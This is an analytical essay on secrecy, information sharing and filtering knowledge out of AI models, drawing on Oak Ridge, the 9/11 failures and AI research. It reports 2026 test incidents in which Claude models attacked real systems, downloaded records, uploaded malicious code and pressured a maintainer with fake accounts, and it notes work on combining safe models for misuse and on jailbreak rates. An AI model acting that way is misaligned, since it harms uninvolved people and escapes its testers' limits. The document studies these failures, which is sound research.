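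A stronger model can also make the inference for a weaker one. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that models have trouble using facts that their training data only implies. They do better if a model works out the implications in its context and developers add them to the training text. Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models. If an unfiltered model wrote that text, it may state some of the conclusions that a filter was meant to prevent.

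### How much follows from how little

The results for 2024 models can't show what a far more capable system could infer. *That Alien Message*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, makes a very strong claim about this through a story about a world full of geniuses. They notice the stars flickering in a pattern, discover that the flickers encode pictures from another universe, and work out that universe's physics from a handful of the pictures. Their own world is a computer simulation, and the people running it think so slowly that the geniuses outwit them before their simulators notice anything wrong.

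Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence watching webcam footage of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a possible explanation by the third frame. But Drexler held that no amount of intelligence lets a learner derive facts that could have turned out otherwise, such as the vocabulary of a language.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. To pick out one of *N* equally likely possibilities, a learner needs at least log₂ *N* bits of relevant evidence. One frame from a one-megapixel webcam contains millions of bits, far more than it takes to write down a law of gravity, but none of them would help the system guess the Chinese word for "apple". Yudkowsky's example concerns a simple law that affects everything the camera sees, while Drexler's concerns arbitrary facts that leave no trace in the picture.

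Even for laws of nature, a system can think of an explanation without knowing that it is true. At the Earth's surface, general relativity's predictions typically differ from Newton's by about one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to show. Yudkowsky allowed for this by claiming only that the system would consider general relativity, not that it would prefer it to Newton's theory.

Models trained only on old text offer a way to test both views. Researchers at the University of Zurich and elsewhere have built a family of 4-billion-parameter models called Ranke-4B, the earliest of which was trained on text up to 1913. Drexler is plainly right about facts like the date the First World War ended. That model can't work out the date, however well it reasons, because nothing written by 1913 determines it.

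Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has proposed the harder test of seeing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (*'It's Soon'*, The Free Press Journal, October 2026). Unlike the date of the armistice, the theory could partly be worked out from what was already known. Physicists had special relativity and the mathematics of curved space. Astronomers had measured a small drift in Mercury's orbit, about 43 arcseconds a century, that Newton's theory couldn't explain. A model that derived the new theory could check it against that figure without doing any experiments.

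Passing the test would show that a model can reach a major discovery from scattered published evidence, which is what developers who filter data have reason to fear. Failing would show less, because the model might just be too weak. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers normally train on. Developers would also have to make sure that the training data contained no later material, such as a modern preface to an old book.

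### Where reasoning runs out

Mathematics needs no experiments, and in 2026 AI systems made rapid progress there. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. In July the mathematician Terence Tao discussed an AI-assisted counterexample to another famous conjecture in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. He noted that people could check the counterexample very quickly but would have been very unlikely to find it by trying possibilities one after another.

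These results support Yudkowsky's view that intelligence can discover a lot without new data. They are also consistent with Drexler's earlier claim that an isolated learner could work out mathematics and logic. A developer therefore can't expect to keep a capable model ignorant of a theorem by removing the papers that prove it. The same is true of a weakness in an encryption method, if the model knows how the method works.

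Many facts in biology and chemistry have to be measured. Whether a drug is safe or how a cell responds to a change in temperature depends on details that nobody can reliably calculate from first principles. A model that lacks a result needs an experiment, a document that reports one, or enough related measurements to make a good guess.

Filters have the most trouble with the last possibility. For example, Maiwald and colleagues' largest filtered protein model regained some of its lost ability on viruses from measurements of other proteins, but much more on one set of tests than on another. How much a model can infer therefore varies even within one narrow subject. Developers have to measure it for each forget domain because they can't predict it from either general argument.

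### Several models, each missing something

An organization can also restrict each of its systems properly and still lose a secret to someone who uses several of them. Suppose Ward's navy lets one assistant see fuel deliveries and another see the crews' leave dates, but lets neither see the submarines' patrol routes. Someone who questions both might still work out when a submarine will sail.

Permissions on individual files don't prevent this. If an employee may read both sets of records, ordinary labels also let her read a summary of the two, even when the summary is more sensitive than either set. The navy would need another rule covering the combination, and someone would have to notice the problem before writing one.

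When someone combines the outputs of public models, there may be no one who can notice. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt reported in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that a user can combine a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that doesn't, and get results that neither would produce alone. The capable model's developer sees only requests that look harmless and can't see what the user asked the other model, just as the people who released the medical records Sweeney used couldn't see who was reading the voter list.

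Removing knowledge from one model therefore protects a subject only to the extent that the missing part is hard to get elsewhere. Testers who examine the model alone will overestimate that protection. They would get a better estimate by also using the other models, documents and search tools a real user would have, and comparing the result with what that user could do without the restricted model.

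## When needed information is not shared

An organization can fail to keep a secret from its enemies while still keeping it from colleagues who need it. Those colleagues may not know the information exists, and whoever has it may not realize they need it.

### The uranium at Oak Ridge

The physicist Richard Feynman saw this happen as a junior member of the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bomb. The laboratory at Los Alamos designed the bomb, while a plant at Oak Ridge separated uranium-235, the explosive kind, from the rest of the uranium. Feynman writes in *Los Alamos From Below* that the Army kept all information about the bomb at Los Alamos. Senior staff at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and the workers under them did not know what the plant was for.

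The plant kept making mistakes in measuring its uranium-235, so the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting, over the Army's objections. He saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium dissolved in water and asked whether they would handle purified uranium the same way. They said they would. They hadn't known it could explode until he asked about it, and the Army took their alarm as proof that it should have told them nothing.

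The Army had considered the danger. It knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needs and that the plant would never hold that much, but it didn't know that water slows the neutrons that keep a nuclear reaction going, which makes them far more effective. In water, perhaps a hundredth as much uranium is enough for a reaction that could kill people nearby with radiation.

Two groups at Los Alamos worked out how much material the Oak Ridge plant could safely keep together, and Feynman took the results there. He found the situation worse than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the same wall. The remedies were fairly easy and included spacing the boxes out and adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions.

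The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff the safety rules without the reasons. Feynman replied that the staff couldn't follow rules they didn't understand, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless they were told the reasons. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The staff then set up groups to do their own calculations, and engineers began to redesign the plant.

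The boxes behind the wall suggest that Feynman was right. A limit on the number of boxes per room doesn't protect against the boxes in the next room unless the person stacking them knows that neutrons pass through walls.

Feynman tells a similar story about young Army recruits who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos. Nobody had told them what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months. After he got permission to explain the project, they finished nine in three months, nine times the earlier rate, and invented better methods themselves. Some of the gain must have had other causes, because Feynman had also replaced a distracted supervisor and the group had learned to run several problems at once.

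Feynman was an entertaining speaker recalling his own successes, and the National Park Service confirms only that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge, not the details. His memoir also contains a good argument for secrecy. To get to Albuquerque, he borrowed a car from his friend Klaus Fuchs, who had been using it to take the laboratory's secrets to Soviet agents.

### What the CIA didn't tell the FBI

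The 9/11 Commission described a much more harmful failure in its 2004 report on the attacks of September 11, 2001. In January 2000, while following suspected al-Qaeda members to a meeting in Malaysia, the CIA learned that one of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had a US visa. An FBI officer working at the CIA drafted a message to tell the FBI, but a colleague told him to wait, and nobody sent it. In March the CIA learned that Nawaf al-Hazmi, who had been at the same meeting, had flown to Los Angeles. It didn't tell the FBI this either, or put the two men on the government's terrorist watchlist.

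In June 2001, CIA and FBI staff met in New York to discuss al-Qaeda's bombing of an American warship, the USS *Cole*. An FBI analyst showed the investigators photographs from the Malaysian meeting. She had also read intelligence reports about it, but didn't share their contents because the reports carried a restriction on sharing with criminal investigators. A CIA analyst in the room knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he didn't volunteer it. He later said he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information.

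In late August another FBI officer at the CIA worked out that Mihdhar and Hazmi had both entered the country and that Mihdhar had recently come back. The FBI began to look for him, but an analyst told an experienced *Cole* investigator that he couldn't take part, because she thought the rules separating intelligence work from criminal cases forbade it. The commission found that she had misunderstood the rules. The FBI gave the search no particular urgency and assigned it to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. On September 11 Mihdhar and Hazmi were among the hijackers of the plane that hit the Pentagon.

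The commission thought that the FBI might have found them with more people and a different approach, but that even a search begun in August would have needed luck. The important facts are easy to pick out afterwards, but at the time they were mixed in with thousands of other reports. Sharing everything would have given the FBI more useful information, but also more to read.

### From need to know to need to share

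The commission objected that a need-to-know rule requires someone to decide in advance who will need a piece of information. That works for Ward, the engineer in the navy example, because her supervisor knew the spy's recordings existed and could argue that she needed them. But the FBI's investigators couldn't ask for a report on Mihdhar's visa if they didn't know he had one.

The commission wanted agencies to have a duty to share what they learned, an approach officials came to call "need to share". It recommended that agencies write each report first in its most shareable form, keep details about sources separate, and let staff search across agencies. Computers would still control who could open each item. In 2004 Congress created the post of director of national intelligence to oversee the agencies and ordered them to build better ways of sharing information on terrorism.

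Wider sharing makes leaks more likely. If each of *n* people with access has a probability *p* of leaking in a given year, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1 in 10,000 (an invented figure), the chance is about 0.4% for a compartment of 40 people, 33% for a group of 4,000 and 98% for a network of 40,000.

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave the website WikiLeaks about 250,000 American diplomatic cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports. The State Department had made the cables available on a Secret-level network used across the military. Many of the cables had nothing to do with Iraq. After the leak, the department cut off the network's access to them.

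In 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old computer technician in the Air National Guard who had posted classified documents, many of them about the war in Ukraine, in an online chat group. The Air Force's inspector general found that his unit had given technicians intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered, the same idea behind Feynman's lecture to the recruits. The inspector general criticized the briefings for revealing more than the technicians needed and for making it harder to question anyone's need to know.

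Neither leak shows that the commission was wrong to want more sharing. Manning and Teixeira could both collect large numbers of documents that their jobs didn't require, and giving them that access is different from telling the FBI about two men with visas. But opening a database to everyone with a clearance is much easier than working out who needs each item, so agencies that want to share more are likely to share too much.

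### Recognizing a hazard

Developers can train an AI model to refuse certain requests while removing the knowledge that explains why it should refuse them. A model that knows nothing about poisonous gases can't help a poisoner, but it also can't warn a cleaner who is about to mix bleach with an acidic cleaning product.

The evidence on whether a model needs to know about something bad to avoid it comes mostly from research on toxic language, such as insults and threats. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Shayne Longpre and colleagues compared 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. Models trained without the most toxic text produced less toxicity but were also worse at identifying it. Removing the least toxic text instead made models better at identifying toxicity. These models are small by current standards, but later work has found similar results.

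Kenneth Li and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on data with different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts, for *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). Models trained on more of this text were more toxic at first. The researchers then used a technique that shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity. Afterward, the models trained on about 10% 4chan data were less toxic than those trained on none. The researchers think that training on more toxic examples makes a model represent toxicity more separately from other concepts, so it is easier to suppress without damaging the model's other abilities.

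In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Pratyush Maini and colleagues found that filtering alone was not enough. They also rewrote harmful text so that it explained the harm, added examples of refusals, and marked harmful passages during training. Together these measures cut the success rate of attacks on their model from 38.8% to 8.4%. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model from the same project was easier to jailbreak than an unfiltered model.

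Rathi and Radford tested whether removing factual knowledge causes the same problem. They trained models to refuse medical questions and answer other questions. The model trained on data with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model. It may have learned the rule more easily because medical questions looked unlike anything else it had seen.

However, the filtered models couldn't tell one branch of medicine from another. This doesn't matter if a developer wants them to refuse all medical questions, but a model that should discuss first aid and refuse questions about poisons needs to know enough medicine to distinguish the two.

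These results fit the hypothesis of O'Brien and colleagues that filtering removes detailed facts more effectively than it changes dispositions. But the experiments didn't test the kind of situation that occurred at Oak Ridge. In all of them, either the request or the text was obviously bad, whereas the workers at Oak Ridge were doing an ordinary job and needed to notice that it was dangerous. A developer would have to test a filtered model on ordinary tasks, such as checking a laboratory's storage plan, to find out how many hazards it misses.

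### What testers told the models

In 2026 several Claude models did serious harm after their testers gave them wrong information. Anthropic was measuring the models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice target to retrieve hidden text. The testers told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. The usual safeguards against hacking were off, as is standard in such tests.

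Anthropic found three incidents in July after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and later found a fourth. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to break into its fictional target, came across a real company with almost the same name, downloaded its users' records and deleted an account. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, a public library of software. Fifteen outside machines installed the code, and one of them leaked a password that the model used to get into a real company's database. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target and tried to give up eight times, but the command for ending the task didn't work. The model then broke into somebody else's computer.

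At first Anthropic thought that the models had attacked real systems because they believed everything was simulated. If so, the incidents resemble Oak Ridge, and correct information would have prevented them. By September Anthropic had revised this explanation for Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had the same evidence but kept explaining it away, and it clearly said that the systems were real in only 1% of its steps.

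The researchers also replayed parts of the incidents with added information. The table shows how often Opus 4.7 then took action against the real company.

| Information added | Runs with action against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
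| An instruction from the tester forbidding access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made no difference, because Opus 4.7 already described it as real. The model had assumed the company was part of the exercise. The original instructions never listed which systems it could attack, and one sentence about this might well have prevented the incident.

Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Hints that its surroundings were real made it more likely to mention that they might be, but didn't significantly change what it did. Telling it outright that it was using a live computer on the public internet stopped it from uploading the code by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to attack only the named systems stopped it 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps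 earlier.

Permission to stop also helped. Anthropic replayed the incident in which an unreleased research model's target had shut down partway through the task. When the instructions allowed the model to end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time, within four steps of finding the target gone.

The UK's AISI had a similar incident in July, but it had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs. AISI counted 19 such cases in 122 attempts across two exercises, according to its technical report, which the programmer Willison quotes. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

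Cyber Daily reports that AISI also hadn't told the models not to manipulate people, because it expected the models' safety training to cover that. According to the same report, a setup mistake had left the exercises with no apparent solution.

AISI (2026) then replayed the scenario in a simulation and found that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't lower the rate of attacks. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the most extreme.

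Anthropic's flat statement had worked better, but it was tested in a different scenario and blocked only one route. Both investigations also relied partly on simulations, and a model that recognizes that a replay is simulated may behave differently from one facing a real victim. Even so, the results limit the lesson of Oak Ridge, because more information makes a model safer only if the model is disposed to act on it. The workers at Oak Ridge were in danger because they lacked a fact, and since they wanted to be safe, learning it was enough to change what they did.

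In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Developers can hide the purpose of a test from a model and still tell it which systems it may access.

### Facts divided among agents

Companies often split a large job among several AI agents. Under a need-to-know policy, each agent would get only the facts its own part requires. The agents then have to combine those facts when a decision depends on them.

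Psychologists study this problem with group decision tasks called hidden profiles. The facts that every member has favor a wrong choice, but the facts that only one member has point to the right choice when the group combines them. Members don't know that the others have different information. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 review by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups in these experiments spend much more of their discussion on shared facts than on unshared ones, and choose correctly much less often than groups in which every member has all the facts.

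In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave tasks like these to groups of AI agents. In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. They all know that West City is across a bridge, that East Town is through a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a huge fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out West City and East Town, which leaves North Hill, still reachable by its driveway.

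The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 3 tasks | 12.5 | 38.5 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1 agents, 3 tasks | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 |
| Agents based on 15 models, 65 tasks | 8 to 22, depending on the model | 30.1 | 80.7 |

The agents could reason well enough, but they didn't bring up the facts that mattered. On a set of 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 3.7% of the time after an ordinary discussion. When the researchers put everything each agent knew into its first message, accuracy rose to 92.6%. Asking agents to share everything helped less, raising accuracy to only 46.7% on the three tasks in the table.

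Adding more agents didn't help. Discussion improved the score by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, though the result for larger groups comes from only five tasks. Stronger individual reasoning didn't reliably make a group better either. The best of the 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% after discussion. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

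A simple procedure recovered most of the loss. For two rounds, each agent had to state one or two relevant facts and give one reason why the leading choice might be wrong. Each agent then summarized the best evidence and voted. GPT-4.1's score rose from 3.7% to 80%, even though nobody told the agents that their information differed. A procedure like this might have helped at the New York meeting in June 2001, where the CIA analyst stayed silent because nobody asked him.

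But he also thought he wasn't allowed to speak, and the agents in these experiments had no secrets to keep. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) tests whether agents can share what others need while keeping secrets. In one scenario, a manager, a personnel officer and a finance officer plan layoffs, and each has some facts to share openly, some to share only in private and some to keep secret. Agents in these roles revealed secrets and also failed to pass on facts that others needed. The best model scored 0.62 out of 1. Information-flow labels could stop an agent from sending a secret to the wrong recipient, but they can't make it share facts that others need.

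### Defenders who need dangerous knowledge

Security staff need much of the same knowledge as attackers. To fix a flaw in a program, someone first has to find it, and often has to show that an attacker could exploit it before anyone will treat it as urgent. A developer who removed this knowledge from a model would take it away from defenders too, while attackers could turn to another company's model.

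In April 2026 Anthropic restricted who could use its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, instead of what the model knew. It described the model as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". According to HEAL Security's *UK gov's Mythos AI tests help separate cybersecurity threat from hype*, the company limited the first release to important industry partners to give them time to prepare. Under the program, Project Glasswing, selected organizations used the model to find and fix flaws in their own software.

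How much they gained depends on how far ahead the model was. AISI found that the model did about as well as other recent models on tests of individual skills, but could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated network with weak defenses. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (June 2026) estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but found the practical gain in discovering them unclear. This suggests a head start of several months at most. In June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

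Project Glasswing worked much like a compartment, with a list of people admitted because their work required it. Anthropic could withdraw access, which the State Department couldn't do with the cables Manning had already copied. The list had the usual weakness that somebody had to decide in advance who needed to be on it. A small hospital, or a volunteer who maintains widely used free software, may need protection as much as a large company, but a developer is less likely to notice them. They benefit only if someone on the list fixes the software they use.

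When security researchers find a flaw in software, they usually tell its maker first and publish the details once a fix is ready, because publishing earlier would help attackers. The maker then has to decide how much to tell its customers. If it asks them to install an update without explaining why, some will put it off for weeks because they don't know it's urgent. Meanwhile, a skilled attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program and work out what the update fixed.
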